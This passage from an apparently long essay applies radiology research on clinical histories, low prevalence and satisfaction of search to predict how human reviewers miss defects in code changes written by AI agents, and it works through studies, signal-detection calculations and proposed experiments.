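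In other cases, a history may just make readers more willing to report something. Four readers saw ambiguous chest X-rays of children, some of which were normal. They reported more signs of disease in the normal ones when the history suggested bronchiolitis, a lung infection. In a study of CT reports, five requests contained incorrect information, and three of the five reports became less accurate after the reader saw it. However, a study of 247 chest X-rays found no significant difference in performance with and without a history.

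Radiologists also often leave out what nobody asked about. When the request included a question about where the tip of a child's feeding tube was, 95% of reports gave its position. When it didn't, only 31% did, although this figure comes from very few cases. The figures measure only what radiologists wrote, and a radiologist may notice that a tube is in the right place but not think it worth mentioning.

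### Asking reviewers to look for security problems

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested how instructions affect code reviewers. They asked 150 participants, mostly software engineers, to review 160 lines of Java code that registered users of a web service. The researchers had planted two vulnerabilities, defects that an attacker could exploit. When a database query failed, the code wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break quickly. The researchers told participants to assume that the code passed all its tests, so these were silent defects.

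Braz and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group got no special instructions. Another learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. The other two got the same instructions plus a checklist. The standard checklist had 22 items from a list by OWASP, a web security foundation, and the tailored one had only the seven items relevant to this code.

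| Group | Participants | Found the password leak | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security instructions | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Security instructions | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Instructions and standard checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Instructions and tailored checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Participants without security instructions found 12% of the vulnerabilities overall, and those given only security instructions found 54%. Braz and colleagues say the instructions made detection eight times more likely, but that figure is an odds ratio. The detection rate was about 4.4 times as high.

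In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, developers who missed a vulnerability during code review then learned that there was one and looked again. Many found it, but a second look might have helped even without the warning. The 2022 experiment avoids this problem because each participant reviewed the code only once. Its main weakness is that 357 of the 522 people who opened it didn't finish, so those who did may have been more patient than most reviewers.

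Braz and colleagues don't report false alarms, so we can't tell whether the instructions raised d′ or only lowered the criterion. The breast mass study suggests that reviewers who concentrate on security might miss more ordinary bugs, but this experiment couldn't test that because the code had no other planted defects.

Participants seem to have missed the two vulnerabilities for different reasons. Those without security instructions most often said they missed the password leak because they were concentrating on something else. One was "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". For MD5, the most common reason was a lack of knowledge or experience. Three participants also said that finding this kind of problem wasn't their responsibility.

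### Why the checklist added little

Both checklist groups also had the security instructions, so the experiment measured only what a checklist adds to those instructions. A checklist can direct a reviewer's attention to security, but the instructions had already done that. Some participants ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing their review.

A checklist can't easily make up for missing knowledge either. One participant had considered the use of MD5 and thought it was a good choice. A reminder to check that the algorithm is strong doesn't help someone who already believes it is. Nartker and colleagues' checklist worked on a simpler problem, because anyone can recognise a hat once they pay attention to it.

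The experiment doesn't rule out a useful benefit from the tailored checklist. Judging by the regression results, the checklist could have multiplied the odds of finding MD5 by anything from about 0.4 to about 4, compared with the instructions alone. The experiment also leaves open whether a checklist would keep reviewers searching after they had found a first defect.

### Predictions for pull request descriptions

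Suppose an agent describes a change as speeding up a shop's search page by storing recent results. The reviewer will probably check whether the stored results are correct and how long they last. They may pay less attention to another line in the same diff that lets customers see each other's orders.

Radiology research predicts that an accurate description of a code change will help reviewers find defects related to its stated purpose, especially if they read the description before the diff. It also predicts that a narrow description will make them miss more defects outside that purpose. An inaccurate description should mislead them, particularly if they have no other way to know what the code is meant to do.

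The evidence that descriptions help is stronger than the evidence that they hurt. Several experiments have found that a good clinical history improves accuracy, whereas the study of liver and kidney donors found no clear drop in accuracy for the other organ. Any harm may also be smaller in code review, because reviewers will probably read all of a short diff anyway.

An experimenter could test both predictions by planting two defects in one diff, one in the stored search results and one in the customers' permissions. One group of reviewers would get a description of the search work, a second would get a description of the permissions work, and a third would only be asked to look for problems. If descriptions direct attention as clinical histories do, reviewers who get a description should find the defect it covers more often than the third group, and the other defect less often. If they find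 the other defect as often as the third group does, the predicted harm is absent. The experiment should also include a version of the diff without defects, to show whether a description changes d′ or only the criterion.

Some of Khojah and colleagues' participants compared the code with the prompt. This can show where an agent hasn't done what the developer asked, but it is less helpful for noticing changes nobody asked for, which is a reason to look for those in a separate pass.

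### Which vulnerabilities reviewers caught in Chromium OS

In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied reviews from Chromium OS, an open-source operating system. They compared 516 reviews in which someone had identified a security defect with 374 in which reviewers had approved a change that contained one. They found the identified defects by searching review comments for 105 security-related terms and checking the results by hand, and the missed ones by tracing security defects that developers fixed later back to the changes that introduced them.

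Reviewers were more likely to catch vulnerabilities they could recognise from a few lines of code than ones that required them to run the code or understand more of the program. For example, they more often caught an unsafe method or a wrongly calculated buffer size than a failure to check a user's input or a mistake in how long the program keeps a resource.

This pattern fits the earlier point about evidence outside the diff, but reviewers can still miss a problem that is visible in a few lines. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, only one of the 33 participants without security instructions found such a problem, a password leak.

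Paul and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to 18 attributes of the reviews. Given one successful review and one failed one, the model correctly identified the successful one about 91% of the time. Reviewers were less likely to catch a vulnerability when the change covered more directories, and more likely to catch one when the change was a bug fix. A bug fix may make reviewers more suspicious, but the study didn't measure what they expected.

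Developers who had done more reviews were more likely to miss vulnerabilities. This resembles the finding that experts aren't much better than non-experts at noticing the unexpected. It could also be because projects give their most experienced reviewers the hardest changes or too many reviews.

The study can't provide a miss rate because the numbers of successes and failures depend on how the researchers searched for them, and neither group includes undiscovered vulnerabilities. The reviews date from 2011 to 2019, before AI coding agents were in use.

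### Defects that someone put there on purpose

An author who wants to do harm can use reviewers' habits to hide a defect in a code change. Tumours and accidental code defects aren't placed to escape notice, although some kinds of accidental defect are much harder to notice than others.

Suppose that a share pᵢ of accidental defects are of kind i, and that reviewers miss a share mᵢ of that kind. Their overall miss rate for accidental defects is then a weighted average:

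accidental miss rate = Σ pᵢmᵢ

An author who knew these miss rates could choose the kind of defect that reviewers miss most often. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, participants without security instructions missed 97% of the password leaks and 79% of the uses of MD5. If accidental defects were evenly split between the two kinds, these reviewers would miss 88% of them, but they would miss 97% if an author always chose the kind that was harder to spot. With security instructions, reviewers would miss 46% of the evenly split defects and 54% of the harder kind.

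The difference could be larger outside the experiment, because Braz and colleagues chose two vulnerabilities that a reviewer could reasonably find. Both were well known and on the OWASP checklist, and two security engineers found them in a trial run. A malicious author would try to choose vulnerabilities that are hard to find. The author of a change also usually writes its description, which can influence what the reviewer expects. A doctor who refers a patient for a scan may give a misleading history by mistake, but has no reason to direct the radiologist away from the tumour.

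Malicious authors may not know what a particular reviewer tends to miss, and a defect has to be useful to them, which rules out many of the places where it would be hardest to see. Code that serves a hidden purpose may also look out of place. Still, miss rates from radiology are probably too low for malicious defects, and a team that tests its reviewers only with ordinary bugs will probably overestimate how many malicious ones they would catch.

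## Why rare defects are missed more often

Reviewers' expectations also depend on how often they have found defects. After reviewing two hundred sound pull requests, a reviewer has good reason to expect the next one to be sound too. People are more likely to miss things they rarely find, which is called the prevalence effect. It matters for reviewing AI agents' code because serious defects become rarer as the agents improve.

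### The effect in the laboratory

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated the effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Participants looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent objects that resembled the contents of an X-rayed suitcase. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and up to 30% when only 1% did, according to *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017).

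Psychologists already knew that people monitoring a screen often miss rare signals. Those signals soon vanish, so a brief lapse of attention is enough to miss one. In the 2005 experiment, however, each display stayed on the screen until the participant answered. Code reviewers can likewise look at a diff for as long as they like.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches where targets were rare (usually in 2–5% of displays) with searches where about half of the displays had one. When targets were rare, people's criterion, meaning how much evidence they needed before reporting a target, was on average 1.8 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1). Their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, which could be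 due to chance. The criterion shifted more when the difference in prevalence was larger.

The average shift may be an overestimate. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, perhaps because small studies with weak results were less likely to be published. The team also left out more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons because the data were insufficient. The team still thinks the missing results would be unlikely to reverse the finding.

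### A stricter criterion and earlier quitting

In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) proposed that prevalence affects both how much evidence people need before they accept an item as a target and how long they search before giving up. In their experiments, people needed more evidence and gave up sooner as targets became rarer, but d′ (a measure of how well they could tell targets from non-targets) and the time they took to find targets didn't change.

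A stricter criterion makes people dismiss targets they have looked at (decision errors), and quitting early leaves some targets unseen (search errors). Kunar and colleagues describe an eye-tracking study in which most misses of rare targets were search errors.

Hit and false-alarm rates alone may not show whether a reviewer stopped searching early or raised their criterion for reporting a defect. A reviewer who stops halfway through a diff misses the defects in the second half and raises no false alarms there, so both rates fall, as they do when the criterion rises.

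Making people slow down doesn't solve the problem. Participants still missed rare targets more often when researchers told hasty ones to take longer, or set a minimum time before an answer. Some misses happened because people had got used to pressing the "absent" key and pressed it out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff reduced the effect by letting participants correct their last answer, but it persisted in later experiments that also allowed corrections.

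Radiologists also spend less time on an image when they expect fewer abnormalities. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* analyses two studies by Reed and colleagues, each with 22 experienced readers. The researchers told readers that 9, 15 or 22 of 30 chest X-rays were abnormal; the true number was 15. Readers spent an average of 8–10 seconds on each normal image when they expected 9 abnormal ones, and 17–18 seconds when they expected 22.

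The shorter viewing times may not have reduced accuracy much. Mallett, Fanshawe and colleagues note in *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making* that eye-tracking studies of chest X-rays found longer viewing at higher expected prevalence but no difference in accuracy. However, the lowest prevalence that Reed and colleagues told their readers to expect was 30%, far above the prevalence of cancer in screening.

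### Cancers slipped into clinical work

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether the effect occurs in a real clinic. Over nine months, Evans et al. added 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 normal, to a hospital's screening work under invented names and records. This raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case.

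One radiologist read each case in the clinic. Nine months after the clinical phase ended, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, where the prevalence was 50%. The researchers excluded laboratory readings of cases that the same radiologist had already seen in the clinic.

| | Clinic, about 1% cancer | Laboratory, 50% cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
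| Normal cases flagged | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| c | +0.16 | −0.28 |

The last two rows are d′ and c, calculated from the first two. For the clinic, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.20) is −0.842, so d′ is their difference, 1.37, and c is minus half their sum, 0.16. For the laboratory, z(0.88) is 1.175 and z(0.27) is −0.613, so d′ is 1.79 and c is −0.28.

The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms wasn't. Most of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were reasonably visible. All six laboratory readers found the same seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

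The criterion was higher in the clinic, as the prevalence effect predicts, but d′ was also lower. If only the criterion had changed, radiologists who missed 30% of the cancers would have flagged about 10% of the normal cases, but they flagged 20%. The lower d′ may be noise, because the clinical figures come from only 100 readings. By a rough calculation that treats every reading as independent, the difference in d′ is about 1.4 standard errors and the difference in the criterion is about 2.9, so the evidence for a stricter criterion is much stronger than the evidence for worse discrimination.

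Wolfe later suggested that low prevalence might cause about half of the misses in breast screening. That estimate assumes that prevalence explains most of the gap between 30% and 12%, which the experiment can't establish.

### Was it prevalence or the laboratory?

The two sets of readings differed in setting as well as prevalence, and Evans and colleagues explain why they couldn't avoid this. If they had raised the prevalence in the clinic even to 10%, the radiologists would have noticed. To reproduce a prevalence of 1% in the laboratory, they would have needed radiologists to read thousands of normal mammograms.

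They argue that any other explanation would have to explain why radiologists miss more cancers in their real job than in an experiment. If anything, they would expect radiologists to be more motivated when they think the patients are real. They also note that the errors changed in the same way as in laboratory studies of prevalence.

This is a good reply to the suggestion that the radiologists weren't trying, but the clinic and the laboratory differ in more than motivation. Recalling a healthy woman in the clinic worries her and leads to further tests, while a recall decision in the laboratory affects no patient. Radiologists might therefore flag more cases in the laboratory even at the same prevalence, which would also appear as a lower criterion. A code review experiment would have the same problem if participants could object to a change without facing an annoyed colleague.

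*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) made a similar comparison with 758 mammograms from a Swedish hospital. Half came from women who received a cancer diagnosis within two years. In the original screening, radiologists recalled 61% of the women with cancer and 2% of the healthy women. When three other radiologists reread the mammograms as a set, they recalled 81% and 33%. Nobody had told these three how common cancer was in the set, but the researchers think the readers gradually realised that it was common.

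These figures imply that c fell from about 0.93 to −0.22, so the criterion was again more lenient when cancer was common. But d′ also fell, from about 2.4 to 1.3, whereas in the American study it was higher in the laboratory. The three radiologists in the Swedish study worked without earlier mammograms or patient histories, which may explain their lower d′.

### Studies that found little or no effect

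Gur and colleagues asked 14 radiologists to read sets of chest images at five levels of prevalence, and found no effect of prevalence on the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. This curve plots a reader's hit rate against their false-alarm rate as their criterion for calling a case abnormal goes from strict to lenient. The area under it is the probability that the reader finds a randomly chosen abnormal case more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

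In the model with two bell curves, the area depends only on d′:

area = Φ(d′/√2)

The function Φ reverses z, turning standard deviations back into a proportion. A d′ of 1.79 gives an area of about 0.90. A reader with that d′ could miss 12% of the abnormal cases and flag 27% of the normal ones, or miss 27% and flag 12%. These two outcomes differ in criterion but have the same area, so Gur and colleagues' result is compatible with a miss rate that more than doubles. Like most of the laboratory studies, it is evidence against a loss of discriminability.

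However, an unchanged area doesn't show that the criterion shifted. A later analysis of the same experiment found that the radiologists' confidence ratings changed with prevalence, which Evans and colleagues consider consistent with a criterion shift. But in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017) say that the radiologists were *more* confident an abnormality was present when prevalence was lower. If so, the criterion shifted in the opposite direction to the usual prevalence effect.

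Miglioretti and colleagues had 83 radiologists read test sets of about 110 mammograms, 15 or 30 of which showed cancer. The radiologists knew that cancer was more common than in screening, but not how common. Depending on the set, they detected 72–83% of the cancers, compared with 73–83% in clinical readings of the same mammograms. They correctly cleared 62–69% of the women without cancer, compared with 47–62% in the clinic. The prevalence effect predicts fewer misses and more false alarms in the test sets, but the study found neither.

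Differences between the clinical and study readings could have hidden a prevalence effect. Radiologists outside the study had made 80% of the clinical readings, and participants viewed digitised films on ordinary computers, which may have made abnormalities harder to see. Even so, the study had far more readers than the clinic experiment, and its result is a good reason not to treat the jump from 12% to 30% as typical.

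High-prevalence tests also seem to predict performance in ordinary work poorly. Radiologists' scores on the sets with 30 cancers had almost no correlation with their clinical performance. When the sets had 15 cancers that were harder to find, the correlation for sensitivity was 0.46, with a plausible range of 0.16 to 0.69. A programmer's score on an exercise full of bugs may likewise be a poor predictor of how well they review code day to day.

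### Experts and feedback

Kunar and colleagues found the prevalence effect when laboratory participants searched real mammograms for a particular kind of cancer. The participants weren't practising radiologists, but Wolfe reports similar effects in staff who read cervical smears and in newly trained airport screeners. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices across the studies they combined.

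Feedback seems to matter more than expertise. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) showed images of white blood cells to 25 novices and 21 medical professionals, most of them laboratory technologists. Participants had to identify blast cells, which are often a sign of leukaemia. Partway through, the share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20% without announcement.

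When participants learned after each answer whether they were right, both groups became stricter about reporting blast cells as the cells became rarer, though the professionals shifted less. Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed significantly. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to keep misses and false alarms in balance, so when targets become rare and feedback shows that most of their errors are false alarms, they report fewer targets.

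The radiologists in the clinic had a strict criterion even though they rarely learned whether they were right. Lyu and colleagues think that knowing a disease is rare can have the same effect as feedback. In their experiment, professionals who began without feedback were already strict when half the cells were blast cells, perhaps because they were used to seeing fewer at work.

Code reviewers probably get uneven feedback. If they object to sound code, the author may correct them within minutes, but a defect they miss may not be found for months, and someone else may fix it. Reviewers who try to balance the errors they hear about would object less often than their real errors justify.

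Without feedback, rarity can also have the opposite effect. In experiments by Levari and colleagues, people judging whether dots were blue or purple called more of the ambiguous dots blue as blue dots became rare. People also rejected more ethically ambiguous research proposals when clearly unethical ones became rare. Reviewers who seldom see serious bugs might likewise start to treat awkward variable names as defects. But according to Lyu and colleagues, this effect is weaker and less consistent than the prevalence effect in search tasks, and most reliable where there is no clear standard. So it seems more likely to affect judgements of readability than of correctness.

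*Hip fracture or not?* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2023) found hints of both effects. Doctors and medical students read one set of hip X-rays with fractures in 80% and another with fractures in 20%. Those who dealt with hip fractures in their daily work were slightly stricter on the second set, with a criterion of 0.05 instead of −0.07. The others were slightly more lenient, at −0.11 instead of 0.00. The difference between the groups' shifts was barely significant (p = 0.04), and neither shift was significant on its own.

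### When a strict criterion makes sense

When defects are rare, it can be reasonable for reviewers to require stronger evidence before reporting one. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks they have seen a flying saucer and would be wise to doubt it. The best criterion depends on how rare the defects are and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

Let p be the prevalence, and suppose a miss costs R times as much as a false alarm. Before reading a change, a reviewer should put the odds of a defect at p/(1 − p). The evidence multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that evidence is in defective code than in sound code. Objecting is worthwhile if the resulting odds, multiplied by R, are greater than 1. In the two-curve model, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio at the reviewer's threshold is d′ × c. The best criterion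 is therefore:

c = [ln((1 − p)/p) − ln R] / d′

If half the changes are defective and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion is 0. If only 1% are defective, the errors are still equally bad and d′ is 1.79, the best criterion rises to about 2.6, and the reviewer should let about 95% of the defects through. This sounds absurd because missing a serious defect is usually far worse than raising a needless objection. For a criterion of 0 to be best at a prevalence of 1%, a miss must be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and at 0.1% it must be 999 times as bad.

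By this formula, the radiologists in the clinic behaved as if missing a cancer were about 80 times as bad as flagging a healthy woman. Their criterion for flagging was too strict only if the true ratio is higher. Similarly, a software team can't tell whether its reviewers are too reluctant to object without some idea of how much harm missed defects and false alarms each do.

### An illustration with 1,000 agent changes

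Suppose an agent submits 1,000 changes, of which 10 have serious defects that pass the automated tests. The first two rows below use the radiologists' clinic and laboratory rates. In the third, reviewers have the same d′ as in the clinic but lower their criterion until they miss only 12% of the defects. The rows are illustrative, because nobody has shown that code reviewers have any of these rates.

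| Rates | Defects caught | Defects missed | Sound changes questioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 7 | 3 | 198 |
| Laboratory | 8.8 | 1.2 | 267 |
| Clinic d′, lower criterion | 8.8 | 1.2 | 420 |

Reviewers would catch 1.8 more defects at the laboratory rates than at the clinic rates, but they would also raise 69 more mistaken objections, or about 39 for each extra defect. If each objection takes ten minutes to resolve, that is over six hours of work per extra defect, which would be little for a security hole but a lot for a misaligned button.

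If the team only persuades its reviewers to object more readily, each extra defect they catch will come with about 123 mistaken objections, which take up more than 20 hours. The laboratory rates look better partly because d′ was higher in the laboratory, and encouraging people to speak up may not raise d′ at all.

### What happens as agents improve

Radiology research predicts that reviewers will catch a smaller share of the remaining defects as agents make fewer of them. This doesn't mean that more defects will escape. If N is the number of changes, p the share with a defect and m the share of defects that reviewers miss, then:

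escaped defects = N × p × m

When p falls, m should rise, so the number of defects that escape review depends on which changes more. At the radiologists' miss rates, 1,000 changes with a prevalence of 50% contain 500 defects, of which 60 escape. At a prevalence of 1%, they contain 10 defects, of which 3 escape. Reviewers miss 30% of the defects in the second case, compared with 12% in the first, but the program is far safer because fewer defects escape.

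A small improvement in the agent could let more defects through review. If defects fall from 20 to 15 per 1,000 changes while the miss rate rises from 20% to 30%, the number that escape rises from 4 to 4.5. This is probably unusual, because small changes in prevalence tend to shift reviewers' criterion only slightly. The miss rate also can't exceed 100%. Reviewers who now miss 12% of defects can get at most about eight times worse, so a tenfold drop in defects must reduce the number that escape if the number of changes stays the same. But a team with a better agent may well merge many more changes, which could increase the number of defects that escape.

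Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of defects because an improved agent's remaining mistakes are harder to spot, so a falling catch rate in a company's records would not by itself show a prevalence effect. The two-queue experiment described earlier would separate the two causes because both queues contain the same planted defects.

The defects that matter most may be much rarer than defects in general. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of this gap may be because the rarest items were harder to recognise or less familiar to the players. Mitroff and Biggs, whose study *The ultra-rare-item effect* produced these figures,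 note that about 0.5% of mammograms show cancer but fewer than 0.05% show one particular sign of it, a distortion of the breast's normal structure.

Code reviewers might similarly find some kind of bug every day but only once in several years find a flaw that exposes customers' data. Regularly finding ordinary bugs wouldn't necessarily keep them alert to such a flaw.

### Prevalence in code review

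Automated checks may make the prevalence problem worse in software than in medicine. In many large hospitals, according to Lyu and colleagues, a machine screens blood samples first, and technologists see a set in which abnormal cells are more common. A software test suite filters out defects before review, so they are rarer in the changes reviewers see. Better tests therefore give reviewers more reason to expect no defects.

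None of the experiments on programmers described so far varied how common defects were, and defects were unusually common in all of them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a third of the tasks had a silent defect and another third visibly failed the checks. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, everyone reviewed the same file, which contained two vulnerabilities. If the prevalence effect applies to code, the same people would miss an even larger share of these defects in their ordinary work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the short-lived improvement after a visible failure might have occurred because participants' criterion shifted with recent experience, but the improvement is too uncertain to count as evidence of a prevalence effect.

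A direct test would need reviews of about 76 defective changes at each level of prevalence to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between miss rates of 12% and 30%. At 50% prevalence, that means about 150 reviews in total. At 1%, it means about 7,600, or more than 1,200 hours at ten minutes each. Few laboratories could pay for that, but a large company could plant the defects in its normal review queue, as the hospital did with old mammograms, and stop any that reviewers approved from reaching the main program.

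## Whether finding one defect hides the next

Reviewers tend to miss more defects when they rarely find any, but finding one can also make them miss another. Radiologists are less likely to report an abnormality when the same image contains a more obvious one. If code reviewers behave the same way, an obvious flaw in an agent's change, such as a password left in the code, could distract them from a subtler one, such as a bug that sometimes charges customers twice.

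Radiologists call this effect satisfaction of search. Tuddenham and Smith, who described it in the 1960s, thought that readers stopped looking after finding one abnormality because they felt satisfied. Psychologists often call it "subsequent search misses", a name that doesn't assume a cause. The effect accounts for up to a third of some types of radiology error, according to Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*.

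### The same X-ray with and without a nodule

Comparing how often readers find the first and second abnormalities in ordinary images would be misleading. Readers usually find the easier one first, so they would find fewer of the second ones even if finding the first did not make them more likely to miss another.

*Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1990) set the standard design for avoiding this problem. The researchers make two copies of each chest X-ray and add a simulated lung nodule to one. Radiologists read both copies, and the researchers score them only on the other abnormalities. The copies are otherwise identical, so a consistent difference in the scores must come from the nodule. Some of the X-rays have no other abnormality, and the researchers use these to measure the false-alarm rate.

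In the 1990 experiment, readers were substantially less accurate at detecting the other abnormalities when the nodule was present. The experiment can't show whether readers have to notice the nodule first, because it counts every X-ray that contains one, whether or not readers noticed it.

### Did the radiologists stop looking?

If readers stop early because they are satisfied, they should spend less time on X-rays with a nodule. The same University of Iowa group timed ten readers for *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search* (1991). The nodule did not significantly change total viewing time, although readers again missed more of the other abnormalities. Samuel and colleagues did find shorter viewing times in 1995, but their readers had only 30 seconds per X-ray and ran out of time on more than 80% of them.

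The group then tracked the eyes of 20 radiologists (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1998, *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect*). Radiologists looked at the area around the other abnormality for an average of 9.4 seconds when a nodule was present and they missed the abnormality, and for 9.5 seconds when there was no nodule and they reported it. Missed abnormalities also received about the same attention with a nodule (7.80 seconds) as without one (7.45 seconds). The study used only ten X-rays, but its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that radiologists missed these abnormalities because they had stopped looking.

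In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 2000), 20 readers described aloud what they were examining. Their descriptions suggested that most of the misses caused by the nodule were recognition errors rather than decision errors.

### From lower accuracy to greater reluctance

Later experiments changed the account again. In *Satisfaction of Search from Detection of Pulmonary Nodules in Computed Tomography* (Berbaum, Schartz and colleagues, 2013), 18 trainee radiologists read 70 chest CT scans with and without added nodules, and another 14 read a set with more obvious abnormalities. Adding nodules made readers miss more of the other abnormalities but also raise fewer false alarms. The area under the ROC curve didn't change, so the readers had become stricter about what they reported rather than less accurate.

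The group found the same pattern when it studied chest X-rays again, this time using digital images instead of film. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues), 20 radiologists read 64 X-rays with and without a nodule. The first two rows below are midpoints between the readers' strictest and most lenient thresholds for reporting, and the last two are calculated from them.

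| | Without nodule | With nodule |
|---|---|---|
| Other abnormalities reported | 34.6% | 29.0% |
| False alarms, excluding nodules | 11.5% | 7.5% |
| d′ | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| c | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The nodule made readers more reluctant to report (a higher criterion, c) but didn't lower their discriminability (d′). These c and d′ values are rough because they come from averages, but the study's own test also found a clear increase in reluctance to report (p < 0.001) and no change in accuracy (p = 0.93).

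The researchers then reanalysed their early chest X-ray experiments and found both a loss of accuracy and a stricter criterion. So the stricter criterion was there from the start, and only the loss of accuracy later disappeared. They suggest that changes in radiologists' training and practice may be responsible, but say the reason isn't clear.

A code reviewer whose criterion has risen in this way may have doubts about a line but not report them, perhaps because the change already needs more work.

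### New evidence for stopping early

The idea that readers stop early has recently regained support. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, argue that total viewing time is a poor test of this idea because it includes time spent on the nodule. In the 2013 CT study, readers spent 12 seconds less on the slices without the nodule but 9 seconds more on the slices with it, so their total viewing time hardly changed.

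Hollingworth and colleagues built a task that separates searching from reporting. Participants looked for "ghosts in the forest", semi-transparent faces blended into photographs of dense woodland. Each scene had up to two faces, and in scenes with two, one was easy to see and the other hard. Other versions of these scenes had only one of the two faces. Participants clicked on each face they found, answered questions about it, and stopped when they decided there were no more. They had an average of 30 seconds per scene.

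In the first experiment, 60 people without medical training found 58.3% of the hard faces that appeared alone, but only 48.1% of the same faces when an easy one was also present. They searched for 16.5 seconds before giving up when they missed a hard face that was alone, compared with 12.8 seconds when they found the easy face but missed the hard one, not counting the time they spent reporting the easy face.

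Participants who searched longer after finding an easy face tended to find more of the hard faces in two-face scenes (a correlation of 0.54). They also tended to show a smaller satisfaction-of-search effect (−0.32). Neither correlation proves that longer searching prevented misses, because people who searched longer may also have searched more carefully.

The second experiment tested 18 radiologists, fewer than half the number the researchers thought necessary for a reliable result. The radiologists found 68.5% of the hard faces that appeared alone and 50.0% of those that appeared with an easy one. They also stopped searching sooner after finding the easy face. Their medical training evidently didn't prevent these effects in this task, although searching for faces in a forest may not use the habits they rely on when reading X-rays.

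Part of the apparent effect of finding one target first can be a product of how researchers count. Suppose participants see 1,000 scenes with both faces and the easy one does no harm. They should find the hard face in 583 scenes and miss it in 417. But in about 12% of the scenes where participants found both, they found the hard face first. Leaving those out, because the aim is to study what happens after someone finds the easy face, reduces the 583 to about 513:

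expected rate = 513 / (513 + 417) ≈ 55%

The actual rate was 46%, a drop of 12 points from 58%. So about 3 of those points came from the counting method and the other 9 from a real effect.

Stopping sooner wasn't necessarily a mistake. A third of the scenes with an easy face (12 of 36) had a second face, while half of the scenes without an easy face (12 of 24) had a hard one. Further searching was therefore less likely to turn up a face once a participant had found an easy one. Participants weren't told these proportions, but Hollingworth and colleagues list the rarity of two-face scenes among the possible reasons for early stopping.

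The new experiment shows that people can miss a second target because they stop searching, but it doesn't explain the misses in the 1998 eye-tracking study, where radiologists had looked at the abnormalities for several seconds. The type of image may explain part of the difference. A chest X-ray is a single picture that a radiologist can search fairly quickly, while a CT scan or a camouflaged scene always has more to search. By the same reasoning, an obvious flaw in a forty-file change would mainly make reviewers stop searching early, but in a twenty-line change it would be more likely to affect what they recognise or choose to report.

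### Similar and dissimilar targets

Researchers have two other explanations. The first is that finding one target may prepare people to look for similar ones, so they overlook different ones. The second is that keeping the first target in mind may use up attention and memory that they need to recognise the second. In experiments that Adamo and colleagues review, people searching simulated baggage were more likely to miss a second item when it differed from the first. But they still missed some second items that were identical to the first, so looking for similar targets can't be the whole explanation.

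Similarity between lesions may matter less to people with experience. Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*, tested 34 people with breast-imaging experience and 42 students without any. After finding one simulated lesion, the students found 36.7% of second lesions of the same type and 18.9% of those of a different type. The experienced group found about 29% of each type.

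The two groups together found 52.2% of lesions that appeared alone and 29.6% of second lesions in otherwise identical images. The gap is much wider than in the forest task, but it may not represent clinical work. The experienced readers found no more lesions overall than the students, which suggests the task made little use of their skills. Matching the images reduces the counting problem but doesn't remove it entirely.

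### Remedies that researchers have tested

*Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 2006) tested whether a written checklist would keep readers searching after their first find. With the checklist, the presence of a nodule no longer reduced the 20 readers' accuracy for other abnormalities. But the area under their ROC curve averaged only 0.68, compared with 0.75 for the readers who had described their search aloud in the earlier study of the same X-rays. The checklist may have removed the effect partly by making people worse at reading X-rays without a nodule. The researchers concluded that the results didn't justify recommending it.

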